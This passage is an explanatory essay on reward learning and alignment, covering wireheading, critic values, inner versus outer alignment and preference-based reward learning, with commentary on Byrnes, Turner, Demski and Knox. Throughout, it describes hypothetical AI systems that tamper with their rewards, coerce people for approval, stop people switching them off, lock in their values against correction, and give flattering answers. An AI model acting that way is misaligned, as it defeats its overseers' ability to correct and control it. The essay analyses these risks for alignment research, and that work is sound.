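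That protection may not last once the robot succeeds in tampering. If the parcel robot tampers with its reward once and receives 1,000, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate for the tampered state from 0 to 100. A planner that foresees the five-step break-in would then value the break-in at 59, compared with 10 for sorting.

Designers could try to keep the reward signal out of reach. *AGI and Wireheading*, a post on the forum of the company Numenta, predicts that a "baby" artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities like a person's, would try its reward channel immediately if it had easy access, and then do nothing else. Whether a system would do the same if it got access only once it was mature and understood the channel is "maybe, maybe not", according to the post. So early access is worth preventing, and probably easy to prevent. But Byrnes doubts that anyone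 could keep a highly capable system from manipulating the process that updates its values.

A system can also tamper with its reward without using a computer. If the reward depends partly on a person's approval, the system can get a high score by threatening that person's family. Locking the computer doesn't resolve the dilemma in this case, or in any other where the reward differs from what the designers intended.

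A wireheading system would be dangerous as well as useless. If people would switch the robot off ten steps after it began collecting 1,000 points per step, the shutdown would reduce its expected total of 10,000 points by 3,487. A critic that predicts reward perfectly would therefore assign higher values to plans that also stop people from switching the robot off.

### Judging plans by present values

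Abram Demski has described a design meant to remove the incentive to tamper. The system predicts a future and scores it with its current reward calculator, rather than predicting what number the calculator will output in that future. Under this design, the parcel robot scores tampering at 0, because the current calculator counts sorted parcels and the predicted future contains none. If the robot instead predicted the calculator's future output, it would score tampering at 5,905.

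In an exchange with Byrnes, Demski said that the system should have direct access to its reward function instead of learning a model of it, though he added that writing the function by hand was also risky. Byrnes replied that his design already judges futures by present standards, because the critic evaluates them. The reward function is external to the critic and changes it from time to time. Byrnes said the system therefore has no automatic incentive to wirehead, although it might acquire one if the critic came to value wireheading. Demski found this reasonable but called the whole thing a big mess. He saw no obvious way to give the system evidence that would eventually rule out the idea that reward itself is the goal.

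Byrnes's reply defeats the simplest argument for expecting wireheading, that any system trained on reward must plan to maximise it. But the critic's current values protect the robot only while they are good, and training keeps changing them to fit the reward. Demski's calculator avoids this problem because nothing changes it, but it requires designers to write down what they want.

### Too much updating and too little

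Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) treats the dilemma as a question of how far the editing should go. It concerns "brain-like AGI", a variation on actor-critic learning that nobody has yet invented, in which two kinds of learning run continuously. One improves the system's model of the world, as when somebody learns that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other changes what the system wants, as when somebody tries a new activity and enjoys it. Byrnes rules out stopping the first, because the system can't do anything important without continuing to learn, but stopping the second seems less crazy to him.

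If the system's desires update too little, they never come to fit the reward function, which can lead to goal misgeneralisation. If they update too much, they also fit the reward function's faults, which results in reward hacking. Byrnes compares the pressure to fit the reward function to a river flowing to the sea. Designers may block it in one place, but the learning algorithm will keep pushing the desires towards whatever the reward function rewards.

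A commenter pointed out that a system can have both problems at once, although the terms suggest a happy medium between them. Suppose a cleaning robot has to learn that dirt now collects in a new corner, but its reward function also rewards covering its camera. The robot covers its camera at update 1,000 and finds the new corner at update 5,000, and one experience of each is enough for the critic to learn its reward. If the designers halt learning before update 1,000, the robot goes to the wrong corner. If they halt it after update 5,000, the robot covers its camera. If they halt it in between, the critic has both faults. No stopping time works, but blocking the camera update and allowing the corner update would.

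A further weakness of ordinary early stopping, which ends all learning at a set time, is that it relies on the true pattern being simple. In textbook statistics, a model learns this simple pattern first and then starts fitting noise. Other forms of regularisation, such as adding noise or penalising large weights, also favour the simpler pattern. John Wentworth suggested in 2020 that regularisation might similarly steer an AI towards a simple model of human values and away from a more complicated model of how people collected its training data.

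Byrnes objects that the intended goal may not be the simpler one. He thinks a system meant to learn not to lie would first learn not to get caught lying, because getting caught is directly connected to something visible, the other person's annoyance. There would then be no early period of honesty at which to stop. The stopping rule for a faulty reward also needs the faulty and intended rewards to roughly agree at first.

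He also distinguishes his proposal from the penalties that keep a language model close to its base model, because those limit behaviour and he wants to limit desires. A desire may exist before any behaviour reveals it, as when a person wants to visit Paris for years without going. He expects a useful AGI to carry out plans unlike anything in its training, which a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour would prevent.

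According to Byrnes, a system with fixed desires may still be capable, depending on how much of its work relies on planning, which can proceed with fixed desires, and how much on learned habits, which can't. If the system needs new desires to work well, designers could allow them but keep them weak.

A frozen critic can also lose accuracy. The frozen critic that served as a language model's reward became more lenient because the model learned to write answers that the critic overrated. Freezing a critic stops it from learning to value a loophole in the reward function, but an actor can still find loopholes in the critic.

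### Writing a goal into the critic

Designers could set a good value directly instead of waiting for training to produce one at the right moment. Byrnes proposed this in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). He asks the reader to imagine being completely convinced by the person they admire most that the moon is the best thing in the world. This change to the value of one concept would affect many plans. The reader would look at the moon more, perhaps collect moon-themed cards, and strongly oppose a villain who wanted to blow it up.

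The corresponding edit to an AGI has several steps:

1. Train the system until it has a concept of, say, "human flourishing", which it will need in order to understand people who use the words.
2. Find the network activity that represents the concept, and check what else sets it off.
3. Edit the critic so that this activity has a very high value, and let its other values fade.
4. Allow new values to form for useful habits, but keep them well below the value of the chosen concept.

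Suppose the critic rates a thought by a weighted average of the values of its parts, with human flourishing at 100 and everything else at 0. The thought of recharging the system's battery then gets 0. The thought of recharging in order to go on helping people flourish might put 40 per cent of the weight on flourishing and so get 40, which leads the system to recharge. After some repetitions, recharging acquires a value of its own, perhaps 20, and the system no longer has to work out the connection each time. But the critic does not record that recharging is valued only as a means to an end. Enough such habits could compete with the original goal, so later updates need a limit.

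Byrnes does not expect the system to cheat by convincing itself that people are flourishing. Someone who loves the moon would refuse an operation that would make them mistake a paper circle on the ceiling for it, because they would judge the plan by their current love of the real moon. The approach only works if the designers pick the right concept. If they identify it by watching which parts of the network respond when someone in a video says "human flourishing", they may find the concept of a person saying those words instead. They also have to make the edit after the system understands the concept but before it can hide its thoughts or resist.

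*Human preferences as RL critic values*, by Seth Herd (2023), makes a similar proposal. A developer would prompt the system to think about helping people get what they want, then press a button that raises the value of every concept then active. Herd draws on neuroscience to argue that values reside in a critic. If a red light comes on exactly three seconds before a mouse gets food, the mouse's dopamine system, which seems to signal errors in predicted reward, learns to respond to the light. If food follows only half the time, the response is about half as large. Herd suggests that the same machinery makes people value abstractions such as freedom, but acknowledges that the precise evidence comes from animals and short, simple predictions.

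In reply, a commenter argued that heroin would greatly excite his reward system, yet he doesn't want it, so the information about what he values must be in the actor. This seems to confuse the reward function with the critic. Heroin might well produce a high reward, but a critic that hasn't been trained on it needn't predict one. Herd answered that when people think through the consequences of a choice, a critic assigns a value to each consequence, including the misery of withdrawal. He agreed that habits can operate without the critic.

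Experiments on existing systems support the commenter's broader worry. The CoinRun critic assigned a high value to standing next to the end wall, but the actor ran straight past it every time. Editing that critic would not have changed the agent's behaviour without further training, because the actor chose its moves without using the critic. Byrnes's and Herd's proposals need a system that uses its critic while planning. Finding every copy of a concept may also be difficult, as it was with the buzzsaw signals in another CoinRun agent.

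Wentworth proposed a version called "Just Retarget the Search" in 2022. He expects training to produce one large structure that mixes beliefs and desires, so designers would have to find the part that directs the system's search for plans. Byrnes expects them to be separate by design, which would at least make it clear where to edit.

The concepts themselves may be easier to find. A commenter on Byrnes's plan cited work in which vision models with no feelings of their own predicted how pleasant, exciting or beautiful people would find an image, and language models predicted emotional ratings of text. Such results suggest that a network can represent human feelings well enough for designers to target those representations. The cited work did not test what a planner would do if someone assigned one of them an enormous value.

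### Avoiding experiences that would change one's values

A system might limit its own updates without help from its designers. Byrnes, for example, has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. If he smoked, the reward would change his desires and he would seek out more cigarettes. He judges that future by his present desires and dislikes it.

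The parcel robot could reason in the same way. It predicts that if it tampered with its reward even once, it would stop caring about parcels. Its present critic values a future with no sorted parcels at 0 and a future of sorting at 10, so the robot stays away from the computer. The system now protects the critic's underestimate of tampering, so the error no longer persists by luck alone. An AGI could go further than a person can by changing its own learning rate or building a successor that doesn't update its desires.

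Byrnes expects systems that care about the distant future to protect their current goals by default, because most goals are easier to achieve if the system keeps them. For example, a man campaigning for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him feel at peace with the world as it is. The tendency is strong but not inevitable, since people often accept and even welcome changes in their desires as they age. Another commenter doubted that this exception would hold for much more intelligent systems, because ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them.

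Whether this helps depends on what the system already values. If it values sorting parcels, its designers want it to avoid experiences that would corrupt that value. If it has learned to value scanner beeps instead, avoiding experiences that would change its values stops the designers from correcting it. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, calls something similar "exploration hacking", a name that suggests only the bad case.

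*The technical alignment problem* describes the transition this would require. Early in training, the system's values are close to random, but it is too incompetent to interfere with their development. By the time it is competent enough to interfere, it needs to have values that make it welcome correction. The scheme gives designers no way to ensure that the system acquires those values in time, so they still face the problem of getting good values into the critic.

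### Rewards that depend on what the system is thinking

Human compassion seems to resist the pressure to do whatever goes unpunished. Byrnes illustrates this with an all-powerful being called Omega, who offers a person a series of buttons. Pressing the first would put a speck of dust in the eye of an unreachably distant alien and prevent 100,000 people from catching HIV. By the tenth day, pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea. Nobody would find out, but Byrnes is sure he would refuse.

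He contrasts this with an AGI whose rewards depend only on its behaviour and the results. When the AGI earns reward from a small, undetected breach of the rules, its critic learns to value undetected breaches, and the AGI goes on to commit larger ones. The person in the story does not learn the same lesson, because the thought of suffering aliens is unpleasant in itself and so acts as a negative reward even when no one is watching.

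Byrnes's explanation is that the brain has a detector for other people, which innate responses to faces, voices and touch train only when somebody is physically present. When nobody is there, the detector's learning rate drops to zero, but it still responds to thoughts about people, or even about aliens with no faces. Compassion therefore does not fade merely because the people or beings we feel it for are far away.

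Suppose, as a simplified example, that a system has learned through direct contact to value hurting someone at −8. It then repeatedly hurts people it will never meet and receives a reward of 2 each time. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no bootstrapping, its estimate rises to −7 after the first act, to −6.1 after the second, and above zero after the sixteenth. If updates stop whenever the victim is absent, the estimate stays at −8.

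*Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?* compares rewarding thoughts to training classifiers on an AI system's internal activity and feeding their outputs into its reward. A classifier might, for example, detect that the system is planning to deceive someone and lower the reward before any deception occurs. Byrnes considers rewards for thoughts necessary for safety if designers use reinforcement learning at all, but not sufficient. He thinks curiosity rewards, which also depend on thoughts, make misalignment worse.

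Pausing updates can also preserve mistakes. Someone terrified of spiders may meet thousands of harmless ones and stay terrified, because their fear seems to confirm that spiders are frightening. The writer Scott Alexander calls such beliefs trapped priors. Undoing them can take carefully designed exposure therapy. A detector that wrongly classified some people as objects might be just as hard to correct.

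Human compassion may be less robust than the Omega story suggests. One commenter guessed that at least 1 to 5 per cent of people would go on pressing the buttons, and credited much of good behaviour to police and to people's dependence on one another. Another noted that for most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong. Byrnes accepted that indifference is common and said he was using compassion only as proof that such a motivation is possible. That is a fair use of the example, but it leaves designers with a mechanism that often fails in humans, the only species in which it is known to work. The detector and its pauses are also still a hypothesis about the brain.

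### What the system ends up wanting

One advantage of a critic that fits the reward function completely is that people can read the function and try to work out which strategies it favours, though they won't foresee everything, just as they can't predict a chess program's next move. If updates stop partway, the result depends on what the system happened to learn first, which in turn depends on its network, its training environment and perhaps even its random seed.

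Experiments show this dependence on order. In the maze study, agents trained on one object and then another were still influenced by the first object in what they preferred afterwards. Byrnes nevertheless considers this the lesser drawback, partly because it affects a system that locks in its own desires more than one whose designers choose which value to write in. He notes that continued learning can erase accidents of history. For example, a mouse that has learned to like the smell of cheese generally unlearns this if cheese stops following the smell. Halting updates prevents this kind of correction as well as the dangerous changes.

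He thinks the major drawback is that concepts can give unintended results in new cases. "Human flourishing" is a bundle of associations that usually go together. Suppose a system scores it as the average of health, freedom and enjoyment, and an ordinary good life gets 6 on each. A new drug might leave people in permanent bliss but unable to make decisions, scoring 5 for health, −10 for freedom and 30 for enjoyment. The average is 8.3, so the system would prefer the drug, although nobody meant "flourishing" to cover it. Similarly, it is unclear whether "helpfulness" includes talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith.

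A person faced with such a case can keep thinking about it and notice how each possibility feels. It isn't clear what an AGI with a fixed critic would do. It might settle on an answer almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with better ones that start with no value, and end up indifferent to people.

Byrnes thinks the concept of "human flourishing" looks easier to extend to strange futures than it is, because the phrase is largely a synonym for "good". When people ask whether such a future counts as flourishing, they are partly asking whether it seems good to them. An AGI has only the concept's associations, without the human reactions that produced them.

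One possible remedy is to find a goal so precise that no change in the world or the system's understanding could make it ambiguous. Byrnes associates this idea with Jeremy Gillen and does not think it is obviously doomed. But the goal would also have to be safe for a powerful system to pursue single-mindedly and useful enough to help society withstand other, dangerous AIs. Byrnes knows of no concept that meets all these conditions. Some researchers expect a failure to cause human extinction, while others expect philosophical mistakes or a future that is good but not as good as it could have been. Byrnes leans towards expecting a blatant failure, though he admits he has no crisp argument for it.

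### The case for fitting the reward closely

A commenter on *The technical alignment problem* preferred to fit the critic closely to a good reward function and accept a risk of wireheading that he considered low. He argued that large datasets already capture human values surprisingly well, and that a reward function trained on them could rule out many common forms of reward hacking. He wanted designers to train these values in before the system becomes superhumanly capable, so that it would then protect them itself. He thought that deliberately leaving the critic inaccurate would waste a success in outer alignment.

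If the reward function is as good as the commenter hopes, most corrections to the critic are improvements, and blocking them does harm. But a good reward function does not by itself remove the incentive to tamper. The parcel robot's reward was sensible until the robot could overwrite it. The commenter's plan protects against tampering through its last step, in which the system defends the values it acquired early. This is another way of limiting updates, so his plan differs from Byrnes's schemes mainly in how much of the reward the critic should absorb first.

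Others question whether concepts extend so badly. One commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay observed that language models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from human writing and later training. He thinks much of morality comes from culture and argument, not innate social instincts, and would rather the world were ruled by a being with Claude Opus's morality than by a randomly chosen person. Another guessed that Byrnes's own moral judgements, after a day's reflection, would be closer to Claude 4 Opus's than to most people's.

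Byrnes had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that asking a language model about a science-fiction scenario is a weak test, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. His example of a truly new case was the modern world as seen by an ancient Egyptian. The first commenter responded that today's morality would probably look bad to an ancient Egyptian, so it is unclear whether people reliably extend their own concepts to cases that new either.

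In his reply, Byrnes said today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they learn by imitating people. He expects future systems to rely more on reinforcement learning, and perhaps to stop using imitation altogether. He expects competition to favour systems that are more determined and more willing to bend rules. But he conceded that he might have been thinking about the illusion "kinda wrong" and said he was still mulling it over.

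The success of language models is evidence that a network can acquire broad moral concepts and apply them sensibly to many new cases. This evidence bears most directly on whether a system can recognise flourishing when asked. Byrnes's schemes also need that recognition to stay accurate when a planner searches for whatever scores highest, and the Go programs showed how differently an evaluator can perform under that kind of search. A more direct test would give a planning system a fixed value for some concept, let it search hard for plans that score well, and have people judge the plans it chooses.

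## How closely the reward must match the designers' intention

Outer alignment, meaning a reward function that matches the designers' intention, is neither necessary nor sufficient for good behaviour. Two of the cleaning robots show this in a line each:

- Not necessary: the reward function ranks covering the camera above cleaning, 10 to 8, but the critic ranks cleaning first, 7 to 1, and the robot cleans.
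- Not sufficient: the reward function correctly ranks the new corner above the usual one, 8 to 0, but the critic ranks the usual corner first, 7 to 1, and the robot goes to the wrong place.

The first robot's good behaviour was luck, though. Designers who want to rely on good behaviour need a reason to expect it, and alignment researchers disagree about whether that reason should be a reward that matches what the designers intended.

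A perfect match isn't always possible anyway. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that some tasks have no suitable reward function if the reward can depend only on the current state and action. Suppose a robot puts a chair in each of two rooms, and its designers want both chairs on the same side, left or right. For left-left and right-right both to earn the highest total, left and right must earn the same within each room. But then left-right earns that total too. (The designers can get round this by making the first room's choice part of the state.)

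Even when an exact reward exists, it is often something like 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which gives a system little to learn from. According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, experts therefore often use trial and error to find a replacement that gives rewards more frequently. In practice, then, there is usually some gap between the reward and the designers' intention.

### The standard plan

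Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the standard plan for alignment on the podcast AXRP: first develop an objective that captures what people want, ideally exactly, then build a system that has adopted this objective and pursues nothing else. He presented this as one strategy among several, and he doubted that anyone could, in general, sort a system's parts into outer and inner alignment.

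David Silver and Richard Sutton have sketched a recent version, which Byrnes criticises in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A neural network would calculate the reward from measurements relevant to the user's request. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would be used to adjust the network.

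Byrnes objects that these measurements can improve without the user getting any fitter, for example if the system attaches the step counter to a paint shaker. The system could also force the user to exercise on pain of death. Silver and Sutton answer that feedback would identify and correct such faults. Engineers already do something similar when they turn off a system that misbehaves, change its reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while. But a system that plans well enough will plan around a shutdown, much as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It may then behave well only until nobody can correct it.

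Christiano offered a more modest defence in comments on a draft by Turner. He said the reward need not capture the worth of every action exactly. It could just correlate with that worth in the situations the system can reach, as long as the system can't predict where the two differ. This condition becomes harder to satisfy as the system becomes more capable, and a system that understands step counters can already predict some of those differences.

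### Turner's case against the split

Turner thinks the plan misunderstands what rewards do. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that trained systems will not come to care primarily about reward, and that reward is not a measure of how good an outcome is. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he uses this to argue against dividing alignment into inner and outer problems. A reward's only direct effect is to change the network's weights, which strengthens or weakens the computations that led to the action. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue.

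*How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment?* gives the example of a dog learning to stand on its hind legs. The trainer gives it a treat for lifting its front paws slightly. The trainer doesn't care about slightly lifted paws, so the reward doesn't express what the trainer wants, but it helps the dog learn to stand.

Turner's main evidence comes from people. Human reward circuits respond to things like sugar, yet a soldier may throw himself on a grenade to save his friends. If alignment is split into outer and inner, his loyalty is an inner alignment failure, and Turner says the same of altruism and love of family. Anyone who insists on inner alignment therefore rules out the only process known to have produced human values. Turner guesses that this provides about one bit of evidence, enough to move even odds to two to one.

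If he is right, rewards matter most in the early and middle stages of training, while the system's values are forming. How the reward function would score a superintelligent system's plans hardly matters, because such a system could set its own learning rate to zero. A penalty that seems correct can also do harm. Suppose a test makes a system that cares about people believe someone is dying outside the laboratory. The system leaves the laboratory without permission in order to help, and gets a negative reward. The update may weaken the concern for people that made it leave.

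The best objection is that designers can control a reward function much better than they can control what a network learns to value. Turner admits this, and he doubts that anyone will soon have a theory that predicts exactly which values a given course of training will produce. One commenter accepted his account of rewards but concluded that it makes alignment harder, because it leaves designers with even less control.

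Turner replies that the standard plan requires the same missing knowledge. A network that pursues only the reward function would also need a particular internal structure, and nobody has described that structure in detail or shown how to train it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the standard plan is easier, but it doesn't show that designers can safely do without a matching reward. Turner agrees that rewarding good actions and penalising bad ones is better, all else being equal. For chess, where the program can check who won, he would reward winning.

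*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts that current training does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise reward, but argues that capabilities researchers are trying to build systems that do. If a critic's low estimate is hiding a loophole, these researchers are likely to see it as a defect and fix it.

### What Byrnes keeps and what he adds

Byrnes considers the split a good starting point. But he doesn't expect to find separate solutions for the reward and the critic, and he looks for methods that link the designers' intention directly to the critic. His main example is interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents. Designers would need it to edit a critic's values, for instance.

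He also wants much more work on rewards. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he points out that the reward function is a tiny part of a program but has a huge influence on what the system does. For example, reversing the rewards of a program that learns board games makes it very good at losing. Yet he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably spends only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

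He wants this field to work out which reward function would lead to a system that intrinsically cares about people's welfare. He is closer to Turner than their views of the split suggest, because both judge a reward by the system it trains.

One idea in Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* is to have part of the reward function learn, like the detector that he thinks underlies human compassion. Evolution could build a detector for a big spider in plain view, but not for a spider that someone merely knows is behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider brought a negative reward, a person would learn to avoid the penalty by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that a learned predictor extends the negative reward to suspected spiders.

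A reader asked how Byrnes's proposal relates to existing work on inferring rewards from people. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on one such method, which treats the written reward function as fallible evidence about the true one. The system can then estimate when to rely on the written function. The parcel robot, for example, might infer that its designers awarded one point per scan with ordinary sorting in mind, and become cautious about rescanning.

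Byrnes includes such methods in the field but doubts that they solve the problems he worries about most. The system would first have to work out which parts of its model of the world correspond to a person, or to that person's values. It might also stop deferring to people once it had learned all it could from them. He isn't confident that having a system learn what someone wants right now, and then want the same thing, does much to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI. He calls this a "hot take" and says he is not certain of it.

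### Scoring whole policies

Hubinger, the lead author of the paper that introduced the two terms, has since said that its biggest mistake was the assumption that developers would build an aligned model in one particular way, by finding an aligned loss function and training a model to optimise it. He now prefers to ask what kind of model the developers want and why their training should produce it.

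Another proposal keeps two steps but changes what they are. Designers first specify a function $J$ that scores whole policies, and then find a policy whose score is close to the best. The first step succeeds if, for some margin ε,

$$J(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \epsilon \quad \text{implies that } \pi \text{ is acceptable}$$

and the second succeeds if training gets within ε of the best score. Suppose cleaning scores 8 and covering the camera scores 7.9. The best policy is fine, but training that stops within 0.5 of the best score may produce a robot that covers its camera. The scores therefore have to separate good policies from bad ones by more than training might fall short.

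This split doesn't depend on what goes on inside the system. Its supporters see that as a strength, because an AI that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere through incompetence is as deadly as one that does it on purpose.

$J$ has to take account of what a policy would do in situations that never come up in training, which requires a mathematical model of the world. A policy might behave well in the model but badly in reality. One sceptic thought it hopeless to make the model good enough. The reply was that a small error in the model can do only limited damage. If the probabilities it gives to whole futures under the chosen policy are off by at most 1 per cent in total, the real chance of disaster is at most 1 percentage point higher than the model implies.

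The arithmetic is right, but small errors add up over a long future. If the model is off by 0.1 per cent at each step, it could be off by as much as 63 per cent after 1,000 steps.

### When feedback mixes reward with value

How much harm a small reward gap does depends on how often the system can exploit it. This can be calculated in the three-state world of Marklund and colleagues. With the earlier reward of 100 at the goal and average wait of 100 steps, the full circuit yields 99/102, or about 0.97, per step.

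Because this task never ends, the value of a state is the total by which future rewards exceed this average. If the common state's value is set to zero, the stone's value is 97.06, because a system on the stone avoids a wait of about 100 steps and avoiding each step is worth 0.97. The goal's value is 99.03, so the stone is almost as valuable as the goal, although its reward is the lowest of the three.

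Now suppose developers learn the reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The usual method assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and choose the first clip with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

But people look ahead to what happens after a clip ends. Suppose two one-step clips start in the same state, and one of them ends in a state whose value is 2 higher. People who judge by value will choose that clip 88 per cent of the time. The method can fit these choices only by giving that end state 2 more points of reward. So comparisons of one-step clips recover value instead of reward, and comparisons of longer clips recover a mixture of the two.

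Marklund and colleagues call the share of value in the mixture β and write the learned reward, apart from rescaling and a constant, as

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

The table compares two plans under this reward: staying on the stone for ever, and going round the full circuit through the goal.

| Share of value, β | Learned reward per step on the stone | Learned reward per step on the circuit | True reward per step of the winning plan |
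|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1% | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 3% | 1.94 | 1.00 | −1 |
| 100% | 97.06 | 1.92 | −1 |

The system switches from seeking the goal to staying on the stone when value makes up about 2 per cent of the learned reward. At 3 per cent, the learned reward is wrong by 2.94 on the stone and by only 0.03 at the goal, where the reward is 100. But the system can collect the 2.94 on every step, while it can reach the goal only about once in 100 steps. It therefore stays on the stone, treating a means as an end, and gets the lowest possible true reward. If the learned reward is pure value, this happens whenever the goal's reward is above 1.01.

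In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung instead of continuing the game. In *Private Eye*, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and didn't jump up to catch him.

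Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then build up to longer periods. A reward learned from therapists' choices would probably be high for those first short periods. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the AI might repeat the one-minute exercise forever. The company would presumably notice and fix this, but the AI could then repeat another step toward a cure in the same way.

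In another of the paper's examples, people want a system to shut down, so they value the steps that lead towards shutdown. A reward that includes this value could give the system a reason to keep taking such steps without ever shutting down. The paper offers these cases as illustrations, since real feedback is unlikely to mix reward and value exactly as the formula assumes.

One remedy is to model people's foresight explicitly. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a method that scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends, and learns both functions from people's choices. The value function, rather than the reward, can then capture preferences about where a clip leads. But in the three-state world, the separation of these preferences from the reward would have to be about 98 per cent complete before the system behaved well.

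### Mistaking advantage for reward

The same confusion can be almost harmless if the developers learn a slightly different quantity. The optimal advantage of an action is the value of taking it minus the value of the best available action:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens if people choose between clips by how far each one departs from the best decisions. The usual method then learns an approximation to the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Its users mistake this approximation for the reward.

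There is some evidence that people do choose this way. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox and several of the same co-authors found that this account described real human preferences better than the usual one. Suppose every step costs 1 point, and one clip shows two steps towards the goal while another shows two steps away from it. Both clips earn −2, so the usual account predicts no preference. But the second clip ends four steps further from the goal than the first, and most people would presumably choose the first.

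Advantage works much better than value as a reward in the three-state world. Moving on has an advantage of 0 in every state, while staying on the stone has an advantage of −1.97. A system that maximises total advantage therefore goes round the full circuit, as it should. Knox and colleagues proved that using the exact advantage as the reward preserves the best policies in general. They also note that the exact advantage equals the true reward plus a potential-based bonus, with the optimal value as the potential.

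Value and advantage can even be learned from the same choices. If nothing happens by chance and both clips start from the same state, people who judge clips by where they lead make the same choices as people who judge them by how far they depart from the best decisions. From those choices, a method that assigns a reward to each state learns value, while one that assigns a reward to each action in a state can learn advantage. The form of the reward function may seem a minor choice, but it can therefore determine whether the system stops on the stone.

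The most dangerous error in learned advantages is a constant added to all of them, which looks trivial. If clips have equal length, the constant doesn't change how well the advantages fit people's choices, so the data can't determine it. This doesn't matter in tasks that never end, but it can ruin the result in tasks that do.

Suppose a robot can reach a good exit in 20 steps, each with an advantage of 0, or a bad exit in one step with an advantage of −1. Standing still has an advantage of −0.05 per step. If every learned advantage is 0.1 too low, the good exit totals −2 and the bad one −1.1, so the robot takes the bad exit. If every learned advantage is 0.1 too high, standing still earns 0.05 per step forever, so the robot never leaves. A robot that took the action with the highest learned advantage at each step would go to the good exit in both cases.

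Knox and colleagues compared these two uses of the learned advantage in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, and the results differed in only 75 runs. Knox's team had predicted that the outcome would depend on loops, which are paths that return to where they started. If the best loop has a positive total advantage, a system that sums the advantages never finishes, which is right only for tasks that should go on forever. If every loop has a negative total, the system always finishes. They correctly predicted the better method in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both methods did nearly as well as possible.

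Subtracting the highest learned advantage in each state eliminated the difference. The researchers advise against this because it could change the best policy if people had been comparing rewards after all. They prefer to extend clips past the end of the task with steps that give no reward, which moved the highest advantages closer to zero but not to zero.

They also apply the idea to chatbots. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT trained a reward model on people's choices between replies, then trained the chatbot to get a high score for each reply separately, ignoring later turns. This makes sense if the scores are advantages, which already include later consequences, but would be hard to justify if they were rewards, because a reply can affect the rest of the conversation. If developers instead trained the chatbot on the sum of the same scores over a whole conversation, an accidental extra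 0.1 per reply would encourage it to keep people talking.

### Which learned part counts as the reward

The stepping stone's 97.06 has zero error as a critic's estimate, but as a reward it is 98.06 too high, and the system stays on the stone forever. This can happen even if the same network produces the number in both cases, because the system uses a critic's estimate to compare places it might go next but collects a reward again on every step.

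Experience can correct a mistake in the critic, but not if the mistake is in the reward function instead. Suppose people wrongly believe that tidying the cupboard helps to keep the floor clean, so they value it at 5 points when it is worth nothing. If this belief is in the robot's critic, the robot tidies the cupboard, gets no reward, and the critic's estimate falls. If the belief is in a reward function learned from those people, the robot gets 5 points every time it tidies. The critic learns to predict the 5 points, so measured returns show no critic error, and the mistake is now part of the reward gap.

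The boundary between inner and outer alignment therefore depends on which part people call the reward. Byrnes uses "learned reward model" as another name for the critic, while language-model developers use "reward model" for the network that supplies the reward. Similarly, if Byrnes's learned spider detector reacts to a toy spider, the fault is in the reward function, although the detector learned from experience much as a critic does.

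Suppose a chatbot can give a flattering answer that its designers value at 2. Human raters would give it 5, the reward model gives it 9, and the critic estimates 8.

| What counts as the reward | Critic error | Reward gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model's score | −1 | +7 | +6 |
| The human rating | +3 | +3 | +6 |

The labels change what seems to be at fault, but the critic's estimate is 6 points too high by the designers' standards either way. In practice, each part of the error needs different evidence to correct it. More ratings could bring the reward model down from 9 to 5, and the critic's estimate would then fall too. Better instructions to the raters could bring their 5 closer to the designers' 2. Training only the critic further would raise its estimate from 8 to 9, which matches the reward model but is further from what the designers intended.
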